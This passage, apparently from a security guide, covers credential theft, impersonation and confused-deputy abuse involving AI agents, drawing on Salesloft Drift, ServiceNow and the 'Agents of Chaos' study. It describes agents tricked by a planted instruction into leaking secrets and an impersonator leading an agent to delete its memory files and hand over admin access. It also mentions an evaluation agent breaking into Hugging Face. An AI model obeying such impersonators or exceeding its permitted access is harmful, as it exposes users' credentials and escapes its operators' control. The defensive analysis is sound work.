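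Printed output accounted for 73.5% of the faults in the careless skills. Of those 437 skills, 237 behaved properly in normal use and leaked only when they processed the planted instruction, so they would have passed an ordinary functional test. Scanning the code alone would also have missed many leaks, since 76.3% of the affected skills showed the problem only when the researchers read the instructions and code together.

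The study describes 89.6% of the affected skills as exploitable, but that includes any skill that let a credential reach its output, even if nobody outside could see it. Credentials went to an attacker's server in only 68 skills. The 3.1% figure may be too low, because the researchers excluded every skill that contained none of their keywords.

The study also found signs of AI-assisted programming in about 72% of cases where a developer had written a secret into the code. This doesn't show that AI tools cause the problem, because there is no equivalent figure for clean skills. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of public commits (saved changes to code) made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, about twice the overall rate of 1.5%. By December the difference had nearly disappeared.

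None of these studies counts thefts. Microsoft attributes about 10% of the attack activity observed on AI workloads in its Azure cloud to abuse of identities and credentials, and 52% to malicious links. These percentages measure activity rather than damage, and one stolen supplier token can do more damage than thousands of malicious links that fail.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells software for sales teams. Its product Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

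The intrusion began months before those customers lost data. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and dates the first suspicious activity to March 22, 2025. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder used GitHub personal access tokens, which work in place of a developer's password, to look for more secrets, and took others from environment variables. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and obtained customers' OAuth tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that investigators still did not know in September 2025 how the intruder had entered the GitHub account.

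From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's report on the campaign, concluded that the main aim was to harvest more credentials. The intruder searched the stolen records for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On August 9, the intruder also used tokens from another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, found that one of its mailboxes had been exposed, though its Salesforce data was unaffected.

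Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published the most detailed account by a victim. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12 and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days the intruder studied how support cases were structured, counted accounts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. After almost 48 hours of silence, the intruder returned on August 16 to count the cases. The export came the next day, from a different server:

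- 11:11:23: the intruder logs in.
- 11:11:56: a bulk export of the text of support cases begins.
- 11:15:18: the export ends.
- 11:15:42: the intruder deletes the export job to hide it.

Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the logs that remained. Some customers had pasted secrets into support cases, although Cloudflare does not ask them to. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious use.

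The warnings came late and were at first too narrow. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Cloudflare learned of the problem only on August 23, six days after its data was stolen. In its first advisory, on August 26, Google relayed Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days later, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16. Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected.

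The AI had no part in this breach, although headlines called it a breach of an AI agent. In the accounts from Mandiant, Google and Cloudflare, nobody deceived the model or gave it a malicious prompt. The intruder took tokens from where Drift stored them, and the same theft would have worked against a calendar plug-in that held those tokens. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft blames the GitHub compromise, not a weakness in Drift. That is fair with regard to the chatbot, but the intruder found tokens for hundreds of companies in Drift's cloud environment.

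The Drift case is still relevant to agents, because an agent needs the same kind of standing access that made Drift an attractive target. For example, an invoice assistant run by an outside supplier would hold refresh tokens for every customer's mailboxes and ledgers.

### Binding a token to a key

The stolen Drift tokens worked from rented servers unconnected to Drift. Sender-constrained tokens are meant to prevent this. OAuth's two main ways of making them both put a fingerprint of a key inside the token.

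The first is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which the IETF standardised in 2023. For the invoice assistant, it would work as follows:

1. The assistant's program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it includes a proof, a small signed message that contains the public key, the time and the address of the request.
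3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
4. For each call to the ledger's MCP server, the program signs a new proof. It names the type of request and the address, and includes a fingerprint of the token.
5. The MCP server checks that the key in the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, that the proof is recent and that it fits this request.

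A thief who copies only the token fails at step 5. A thief who also copies an old proof can reuse it for the same type of request at the same address, but only while the server still accepts the proof as recent. Servers can block this by recording each proof and rejecting repeats. They can also require each proof to include a random value the server has just issued.

The second way uses mutual TLS. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the program's certificate in the token. When the program connects to the ledger's MCP server, it must use the same certificate, and the connection proves that it holds the private key. This suits a company whose workloads already have certificates. It is awkward when a proxy handles the encrypted connection, because the proxy has to reliably pass on the certificate details. A program that renews its certificate also needs a new token, since the fingerprint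 no longer matches.

Both methods protect a token only if the thief cannot also take the private key. If Drift had kept its private keys next to its tokens, the intruder could have copied both. If it had kept the keys in hardware that prevents them from being exported, the intruder would have had to send every query from inside Drift's environment, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing.

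But even such hardware does not stop an attacker who controls the agent's own workload. As with a misled agent, the program supplies the proof for whatever request the attacker wants to make. A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it doesn't verify which bank account an entry contains. Binding does limit the attacker to the compromised machine, so the attacker loses access once the company shuts that machine down.

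### Short lifetimes and a broker

Cloudflare's timeline suggests that short token lifetimes offer only partial protection. The intruder came back repeatedly over five days, so tokens that lasted an hour would have forced several renewals. But the final visit took less than four minutes from login to the end of the export, so the intruder could have completed it with a single five-minute token.

A thief who also has a refresh token and the application's secret can keep renewing access until someone revokes the grant. One defence is rotation: the authorization server replaces the refresh token each time the program uses it. If someone uses the old token again, two parties must hold copies, and the server can cancel the whole grant. Rotation also works for static keys but takes more effort. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week.

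A broker is a separate program that keeps credentials away from the model and makes calls on the agent's behalf. When the model proposes a ledger entry, the broker selects the ledger credential, attaches it and sends the request. The model receives only the result. The broker has to run where the agent's other tools can't read its memory or files. It also has to fix the destination for each credential. Otherwise, a malicious web page could lead the model to request a call to the attacker's server, and the broker could attach the ledger token. The broker should also remove secrets from whatever a tool returns, because secrets in printed output were the most common fault in the skills that Chen and colleagues examined.

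GitGuardian similarly recommends first putting all secrets in a central vault, then automating their replacement, and finally moving to workload identity. A vault or broker is risky because it collects many credentials in one place, as Drift and Smithery did. A company can reduce that risk by giving each agent access only to the credentials it uses and having the broker request short-lived tokens instead of storing long-lived ones.

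On September 15, NIST (2026) published the final version of IR 8587, official US guidance on tokens developed with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), addresses federal agencies and their cloud providers. The title mentions forgery because anyone who steals a server's token-signing key can make new tokens for any user. In its summary of the draft, KPMG highlights some early steps, including reviewing how services validate tokens, listing the signing keys, checking audience restrictions and agreeing with cloud providers on who is responsible for what. All of these apply unchanged to an agent's tokens. KPMG adds that guidance specifically for AI agents will follow.

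### How theft appears in logs, and what to revoke first

The clearest sign of credential theft is a valid credential used from an unexpected IP address. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, and that any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere was suspect. A customer that had enforced such a list in Salesforce would probably have blocked the attacker's logins. The list has to be exact, because one of the two servers that Cloudflare identified was at AWS, where Drift also ran, and a rule that allowed all AWS addresses would have let it in.

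Other signs from the same case were unfamiliar client software, connections through the Tor anonymity network, a series of queries that only counted records, and a large export followed by deletion of the export job. Where tokens are sender-constrained, a request with a valid token but a missing or incorrect proof strongly suggests that someone has copied the token.

For an agent, the most useful test is to compare two logs. The assistant's program should record every tool call it makes, and the mail service records every request it receives. If the mail service's log contains a request that the assistant never made, someone else has the token. If both logs contain the request, it came through the assistant, and the analyst should look for a compromised workload or a misleading document instead. The comparison fails if users share their passwords with the agent.

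If the intruder may still be inside the agent's environment, the company should isolate it before issuing new credentials there, or the intruder will take those too. Then it should revoke credentials in order of what each can produce:

1. **Signing keys and application secrets**, which can create or obtain other credentials. When Salesloft replaced its central client keys, all the affected OAuth tokens stopped working at once.
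2. **Refresh tokens**, together with the user's grant to the agent.
3. **Static API keys**, which survive the steps above. Salesloft could not revoke its customers' keys for other services, so each customer had to do it with the service concerned.
4. **Access tokens.** Those that a service validates on its own may continue to work until they expire, unless the company blocks them at the service.
5. **Secrets in the data that the thief could read**, such as the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases. For an agent, this includes its mailbox, logs, saved conversations and memory.

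The order is only a guide, so a powerful API key in active use should be cancelled immediately. The issuer has to cancel the credential, because deleting it from a file does not stop it from working. After developers removed secrets from 107 skill repositories, Chen and colleagues still found the same secrets in more than 50 independent copies. Of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

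For credential theft, the answers to the three questions are mostly reassuring:

- **Is the target the same?** Yes. Thieves want passwords, keys and tokens, as before. An agent tends to hold more of them together, and may itself go on to use any others it comes across.
- **Is the way in the same?** Mostly. Published code, infected laptops and careless suppliers are old routes. The model's context and stored memory are new ones, and a sentence in a document can be enough to draw a secret out of them.
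- **Does the old control still work?** Yes, against a thief who takes the credential away. Sender-constrained tokens, short lifetimes and prompt revocation work the same for an agent as for any other program, provided the agent's model never sees the secret. They don't stop an attacker who stays inside the agent's workload and uses the credential from there.

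## Checking for impersonation

A thief who uses a stolen token also impersonates its owner, but many impersonators never steal anything. Some put a familiar name on their own account, and others give someone else's email address to a system that doesn't check it. With a human user, the analyst mostly has to ask whether a service could mistake a stranger for her. An agent stands between the user and the service, so there are four possible mistakes to check:

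1. The agent mistakes an outsider for its user.
2. A service mistakes an outsider for the agent.
3. The agent mistakes a false tool server, or a false agent, for one it trusts.
4. A service mistakes the agent for its user.

The last of these often involves no attacker, because the user gave the agent her password. It still belongs in this class because the service's records name the wrong party. The OAuth standards use "impersonation" more narrowly, for a token that contains nothing to distinguish the agent from the user.

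### An outsider poses as the user to the agent

The accounts employee signs in to her invoice assistant with a passkey, so the program can verify who is giving it instructions. But many agents also take instructions by chat or email, where anyone can use her name.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents of this kind in *Agents of Chaos*. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents built with OpenClaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and stored memory, with unrestricted access to the command line. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and kept administrative control. People talked to the agents mainly through Discord, a chat service.

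One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because a Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, and Ash noticed the mismatch.

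The researcher next opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, or the suspicions it had recorded. It judged from the name and tone that it was talking to its owner, and began preparing a system shutdown on request. The researcher also got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people, to change its name, and to reassign administrative access.

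Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions for it to check in any channel. That would probably have stopped this attack, but it relies on the model to do the check, and OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files. It is safer for the agent's program to check the sender's ID before passing the message to the model. A Discord ID also can't verify a message sent by email. The study shows that such an attack can work, but one success against one lightly protected agent is little evidence of how often it would.

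Email has the same weakness as Discord display names, since a stranger can put the finance director's name in front of his own address. The invoice assistant's program should therefore accept instructions only from the employee's signed-in session and treat everything in the mailbox as material to process. The model may still follow an instruction in an email, but not because the program presented the sender as someone entitled to give one.

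In the other documented case, conventional software made the mistake. ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use for IT support and internal records. Its chatbot can take messages from outside platforms such as Slack, so it needs to know which platform is calling and which employee is speaking. AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, explains how both checks failed:

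1. An outside platform proved itself with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow's new connections for AI agents used the same secret for every customer.
2. Once a caller presented the secret, ServiceNow accepted an email address as proof of which user was speaking. It asked for no password or second factor.
3. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.
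4. Those messages could start an AI agent directly, even one that the company had not assigned to any chat channel.
5. ServiceNow supplied all customers of its AI product with an example agent that could create records in any table. In Costello's demonstration, this agent created a new account and made it an administrator.

Without the last two steps, the flaw was of little use to an attacker. An outsider could write to support staff in an administrator's name but couldn't see their replies. With the agent, this limit no longer mattered, because the agent could carry out requests without the attacker reading its replies. It asked for confirmation before each change, but Costello confirmed through the same channel, still posing as the administrator.

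A confirmation protects the user only if it reaches her by a route the impersonator doesn't control. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe one such route, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent sends its request to the identity provider, which prompts the user on a device she has registered and issues a token only after she approves. They doubt that this method can keep pace with autonomous agents, so a company would have to reserve it for serious steps, such as creating an administrator.

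ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, by changing the secrets and removing the example agent. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and includes a January assessment by the US government that found no exploitation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform* (2026) also reports no evidence of attacks. An attack would have been easy to miss, because the attacker's actions would have appeared under the administrator's name.

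AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. It mainly recommends an old security measure, requiring multi-factor authentication before linking an outside account to a user. The title of the public record classes the flaw as privilege escalation, but under the test for borderline cases it is impersonation, because ServiceNow mistook an outsider for an administrator who really had those permissions. The distinction affects the repair because removing the powerful agent reduced the possible damage, but on its own would have left outsiders able to impersonate any user.

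### An outsider poses as the agent to a service

The intruder in the Salesloft case passed as Drift because Salesforce required only a bearer token. An attacker can also copy the agent itself. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nothing cryptographic distinguishes a copied model, API key or container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run) from the original. Copying is often innocent, since a company may start a hundred instances of one agent on a busy day. The service therefore has to establish whether the company meant to run a particular copy, and some kinds of evidence are much better for this than others.

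| Evidence the service receives | What it proves | What an impostor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A name in the request | Nothing | Send the same name |
| An API key | The caller has the key | Use a copied key from any computer |
| A certificate issued after attestation | The program met the conditions registered for that identity | Take over the program, or start another copy that meets the same conditions |
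| A signed request | The holder of a particular key signed this request | Make requests from inside the agent's own environment |
| A record of which model the agent uses | What the issuer recorded | Run a different model afterwards |

A workload must pass a check called attestation before SPIFFE gives it a credential. SPIRE, the standard software for SPIFFE, looks at details such as the user account the program runs under, a fingerprint of its container image and the cloud provider's description of the machine. A thief who copied the invoice assistant to a rented server wouldn't get a credential, because that server isn't registered.

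An intruder who can start programs inside the company's own cloud account may still pass the check, because a second copy of the assistant, started from the same image under the same service account, meets the same conditions as the original. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that enforcing a single instance requires tying its identity to hardware. A company can at least compare the number of certificates it has issued with the number of copies it started.

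Mutual TLS identifies only the machine at the other end of the connection, so if the assistant's calls pass through a gateway, the ledger receives the gateway's certificate. With the proof tokens that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the assistant's program signs each request, much as it does with DPoP, and the ledger can check the signature against the assistant's key even after the request has passed through the gateway. Block, a payments company, runs this combination of workload identity, proof tokens and OAuth in production.

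The ledger also has to record who holds each key. Within one company, the authorization server can establish this. An online shop that receives a signed request from an unfamiliar developer's agent can verify the signature but has no particular reason to trust the signer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Sybil swarm", in which one party runs many cloned agents that pose as independent traders or reviewers. Signatures don't prevent this, because each clone can hold its own valid key. The service would have to link every agent to an accountable owner and apply its limits to the owner.

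None of this proves which model is running. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with it over time, which they argue would expose a swapped model. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a sign of identity because the same agent can respond to the same prompt in different ways. The two positions are closer than they look, because measurements over thousands of calls might well reveal a different model but can't authenticate a single call, such as one that changes a supplier's bank account.

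### A false tool server or agent poses as a trusted one

When the invoice assistant connects to an MCP server, the server supplies its own name and a description of each tool. The program passes the descriptions to the model, which uses them to choose which tool to call. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to find one another and share work, each agent likewise publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its own name, address, skills and the authentication it requires.

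The publisher can sign the card. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the signature shows which key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but no independent party checks the contents. A fraudster could publish a card for a "Finance Ledger Agent" and sign it with his own key. Encryption doesn't rule out impersonation either, because a web certificate ties a key to a domain name, and a lookalike domain can have a genuine certificate.

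If an administrator connected the assistant to a false ledger server by mistake, the server would receive every invoice the assistant entered and could report success each time, while the real ledger stayed empty. Whether the false server could also get into the real ledger would depend on the credential. An MCP access token specifies the server it is for, so a token issued for the false server would fail at the real one. But if the administrator had pasted the real ledger's API key into the false server's settings, the fraudster could use it at once.

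In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace identity spoofing among agents to self-declared names and shared API keys. They identify two kinds of false claim, one that a trusted developer built the agent and the other that the agent has abilities it lacks. Only the first is impersonation in the sense used here. Better authentication would only confirm the identity of a server that operates under its own name but deliberately misdescribes its tools.

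Attackers have already exploited this trust in descriptions with agent skills, which users also choose by name and stated purpose. Zou and colleagues cite ClawHavoc, an attack that involved more than 824 malicious skills. The weather skill that sent its users' credentials to an attacker also relied on users trusting its description. These cases involve skills rather than servers, and they mix false identity with false purpose, but an MCP server's description comes with no better guarantee.

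The most practical control is a list of approved servers, with the exact address and publisher's key of each. The agent's program refuses every other server, even one with the same name as an approved server. The program should also store a fingerprint of each approved tool description and stop for review if the description changes. Setting up these checks for the invoice assistant, which uses one MCP server, takes an afternoon.

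A list doesn't help an agent whose job is to find new services. For such agents, Zou and colleagues propose that a skill's distributor or a tool's provider issue a signed credential for that skill or tool. The credential names the agent that holds it, so another agent can't present a copy as its own. Before sending any work, the other party checks who issued the credential, who holds it, which permissions it covers and whether it is still current. The proposal is still a design, and its performance tests and detailed proofs are yet to come. It would also depend on careful issuers, since a distributor that signs whatever it receives would issue credentials for malicious skills too.

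### The agent appears to a service as its user

If an employee gives an agent her password, or lets it work in a browser where she is already signed in, the service can't tell the agent from her, so it can't set lower limits for the agent. Passkeys don't prevent this, because the agent takes over after she has signed in. The practice is common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while the rest run them on shared API keys or people's own credentials.

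*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why an investigator can't easily determine afterwards whose agent acted. The affected service sees what the agent did and which account it used. The model's host sees the model calls and which customer made them, but not what the agent did as a result. When an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. Nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations were connected.

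Chocron and colleagues propose that an authority such as the police place a distinctive string, for example an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read. The model's host then searches its logs for that string within a short period. Because an operator who wants to hide can filter out odd strings, the researchers also developed markers from features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular mix of topic and tone in a phone call. The method requires a cooperative host and doesn't work for agents that run their own models.

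#### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US lawsuit has tested whether a website can object to an agent that appears as its user. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but the user's own browser sends all the requests to Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to include a user-agent string (the line in a web request that names the software), which would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

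Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even if users had given theirs.

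The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order and overturned it on August 4. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges read to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the person accessing Amazon was the user. The judges also feared that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of such tools criminals.

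According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon complains mainly that Perplexity doesn't disclose when its agent is shopping for someone, and also that Perplexity sends sensitive data to its own servers. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that when Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, it argued that the decision weakened site owners' power to set terms for agents entering their secure systems. A software industry association supported the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports the association's view that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and left it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions.

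Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to stretch a law against breaking into computers to cover something quite different. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees that users operate the Assistant and that Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon. The appeals court also thought a ban would limit consumers' choices and hold back a new technology.

According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request on September 10 and left its August ruling in place, so Perplexity's agent can keep shopping on Amazon while the case returns to the district court. The August ruling covers only "access" under the two hacking laws. It leaves other claims open and allows Amazon to set rules for its customers through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks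 whether Amazon could now sue those customers instead. Ropes & Gray add that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a site directly from its developer's servers.

Treating the user as the actor decides who accessed Amazon under these laws, but neither side's legal position lets Amazon see whether she or the Assistant chose a purchase she later disputes. A signed request could supply that information, but the agent's developer has to be willing to send it. Perplexity had an obvious reason not to identify its agent, since Amazon had already said it would not allow the agent.

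Inside a company, on-behalf-of tokens avoid the problem. Where an outside site doesn't accept them, the user can open a separate account with a low spending limit for the agent, if the site's terms allow it. The agent's program should also log everything it does, so that the user can at least tell the agent's actions from her own.

### What the logs show

When an outsider poses as the user, the logs of the services the agent calls look normal because the real agent made the calls. The agent's own log contains the evidence if it records the permanent account ID and channel behind each instruction, not just a display name. One warning sign is a sensitive request at the start of a new conversation from an ID that has never given instructions before. In a case like ServiceNow's, the sign is an agent running for an administrator who had not signed in.

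A false agent, like a token thief, leaves calls in the service's log that are missing from the real agent's log. If the agent has called a false server, its own log will contain a call that the genuine server never received. Otsuka and colleagues warn that records of MCP calls are scattered across the logs of separate tools with nothing to link them. Comparing the logs is therefore much easier if the agent's program gives each task an identifier and sends it with every call.

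An agent that uses its user's login is the hardest to detect. The service may notice very fast clicks or a session that runs all night, but a user's ordinary script can produce the same signs, and a slow agent looks like a person. The service could reliably tell the agent from its user only by checking the agent's own log, which it doesn't have.

The answers to the three questions differ by who mistakes whom:

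| Mistake | Is the target the same? | Is the way in the same? | Does the old control still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes an outsider for its user | Yes, the user's authority | Partly. False names are old, but a model may accept one because the tone seems right | Yes, if conventional software verifies the sender before the model reads the message |
| A service takes an outsider for the agent | Yes, access to the service | Mostly. Copied keys are old, and an agent is as easy to copy as other software | Yes, with attestation and signed requests, except against an intruder inside the approved environment |
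| The agent takes a false server or agent for a trusted one | Yes, data and credentials | Mostly. Lookalike names are old, but a model may now choose a tool by its description | Yes for a fixed list of approved servers, but not yet for agents that look for new ones |
| A service takes the agent for its user | Often there is no attacker and so no target | Yes, a shared password or an open session | No. The sign-in was genuine, so checking it more strictly changes nothing. The agent needs an identity of its own |

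## Checking for abuse of delegated authority

An agent can have its own identity, hold a token that its user approved, and still use that token on behalf of the wrong party. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this problem arose about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also collected statistics and wrote them to a file in a protected directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had found out the billing file's name specified that file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

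The operating system had correctly identified the caller as the compiler, which had permission. Checking the user's permissions instead would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the compiler from saving its statistics. Hardy also rejected making the compiler inspect file names, because some users had good reason to write to that directory and someone would have had to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

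In Hardy's analysis, the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to tell the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between them. With it, the compiler could have requested the billing file on the user's authority, and the request would have failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some of those authorities did not involve files.

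Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

An OAuth token is only partly like a capability. The invoice assistant's token carries permission to create ledger entries, but the model separately chooses the supplier and the bank account. The same split between naming a thing and having permission to use it caused the confused deputy problem at Tymshare. Even a true capability would control only which record the assistant could write to, not whether what it wrote there was true. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines what it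 means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It relates this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted data.

### The condition for an agent

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state when an agent becomes a confused deputy. They write R for the set of permissions, so (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. The agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a target at the request of an authenticated user and both of these hold:

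- (user, target) ∉ R, so the user may not access the target.
- (agent, target) ∈ R, so the agent may.

In one example, an employee asks a company's agent to show her everyone's salary. She has signed in properly, but she has no permission to read the human resources database. The agent has that permission because it does administrative work there. It runs the query with its own credentials, the database accepts them, and the employee gets the list.

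The agent should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own. To enforce this, the company can send the database a token that identifies her, and have the database answer only if she and the agent both have permission. The database would then give the list to a payroll manager who asked the same question, but not to the employee.

This is abuse of delegated authority under the test for borderline cases. The company granted the agent its permission, but for administrative work. The employee has gained something she was never granted, which is why Siu and colleagues also describe the agent as a route to privilege escalation.

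The condition works well as a warning, but it is both too broad and too narrow to define abuse. A company might deliberately let the agent tell any employee the average salary in her department. That meets the condition, since she can't read the database herself, but nobody has done anything wrong. The condition also misses every case of abuse in which the user has permission. An employee is allowed to read her own mail, so the condition doesn't flag an assistant that sends her mail to a stranger. Siu and colleagues cover such cases with a separate requirement that each action serve the user's task, which is much harder to verify than a permission.

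### Exchanging one token for another

The database can check the employee's permissions only if her identity reaches it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, define the usual way to carry it from one service to the next. For the invoice assistant, the exchange works as follows:

1. The assistant calls the finance department's MCP server with a token issued for that server.
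2. The MCP server authenticates itself to the authorization server and submits the token it received, now called the subject token. It names the ledger as the target and the scope it wants.
3. It can also submit an actor token, which proves its own identity.
4. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its policy. The subject token may contain a claim called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for the employee.
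5. The authorization server issues a new token for the ledger, and the MCP server uses it there.

The standard includes a sample of the resulting on-behalf-of token. The table shows its main claims beside the ones that the ledger might receive.

| Claim | Sample in the standard | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | user@example.net | The accounts employee |
| Actor (`act`) | admin@example.net | The MCP server, with the assistant recorded inside the claim as an earlier actor |
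| Scope (`scope`) | "status" and "feed" | Creating ledger entries |
| Audience (`aud`) | A service called "cooperation-context" | The ledger |
| Expiry (`exp`) | One hour after issue | Five minutes after issue |

Step 3 determines whether the exchange can produce delegation or only impersonation. As technical terms, neither implies an attack. Under delegation, the MCP server keeps its own identity and the token names both the server and the employee. Under impersonation, the token names only the employee, so the ledger can't tell the server from her. An administrator may choose impersonation because an old ledger can't read an actor claim, but the ledger's log then doesn't record the agent. A request without an actor token can only produce impersonation, and a request with one may still do so, because the authorization server decides whether to name both parties. The analyst should therefore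 decode a real token from the installation and check whether it names the actor.

Under the standard, the ledger may base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main claims, and must treat earlier actors as information only. The assistant is an earlier actor, so the ledger can't refuse an entry or apply a lower limit because an AI agent was involved. The authorization server has to build any such limit into the scope when it issues the token.

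Reviewers should also check whether the authorization server accepts token exchanges from unauthenticated callers, because a thief can then use one stolen token to get several others. They should also look for requests that list several scopes and several services, since such a request covers every scope at every service. A program that needs to read mail and write to the ledger should request two tokens, because a combined request may also give it permission to write mail.

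### Consent obtained by deception

An attacker can ask a user to grant a token instead of stealing one. The attacker registers an application under a plausible name, such as "Invoice Helper", and sends an employee a link to her company's genuine sign-in page. She signs in with her passkey and approves the request. The authorization server then issues a token to the attacker's application, as it would to any other approved application.

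The server issued the token to the attacker's own application with the employee's approval. Obtaining that approval is abuse of delegated authority, and using the false name is impersonation. The case isn't credential theft under the first question of the borderline test, because the credential the attacker obtained didn't belong to another party. The company has to withdraw the grant, since changing the password may leave it in place.

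Agents make this deception easier in two ways. First, MCP long relied on dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself and receive an identifier. South objects that this fills a service with clients that have no link to a real developer, so a name on the consent page proves little. Under the current MCP rules, the preferred identifier is a web address where the client publishes its details, which at least ties the client to a domain.

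Second, agents can make more requests than a person can carefully review. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. That instruction could produce hundreds of calls in seconds. If each needed approval, the analyst would soon approve them without reading. South suggests approving a policy in advance, such as a spending limit, and asking again only for unusual requests. A company can also restrict which applications its staff may approve, which is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a busy person noticing something odd.

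### A proxy that reuses earlier consent

Some attacks avoid the consent page altogether. Many MCP servers are proxies, which connect agents to another company's service, such as file storage. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that is possible when four conditions hold together:

- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the storage service, whichever agent is calling.
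- The proxy lets new clients register themselves.
- The storage service's authorization server remembers the user's first approval in a browser cookie.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client separately.

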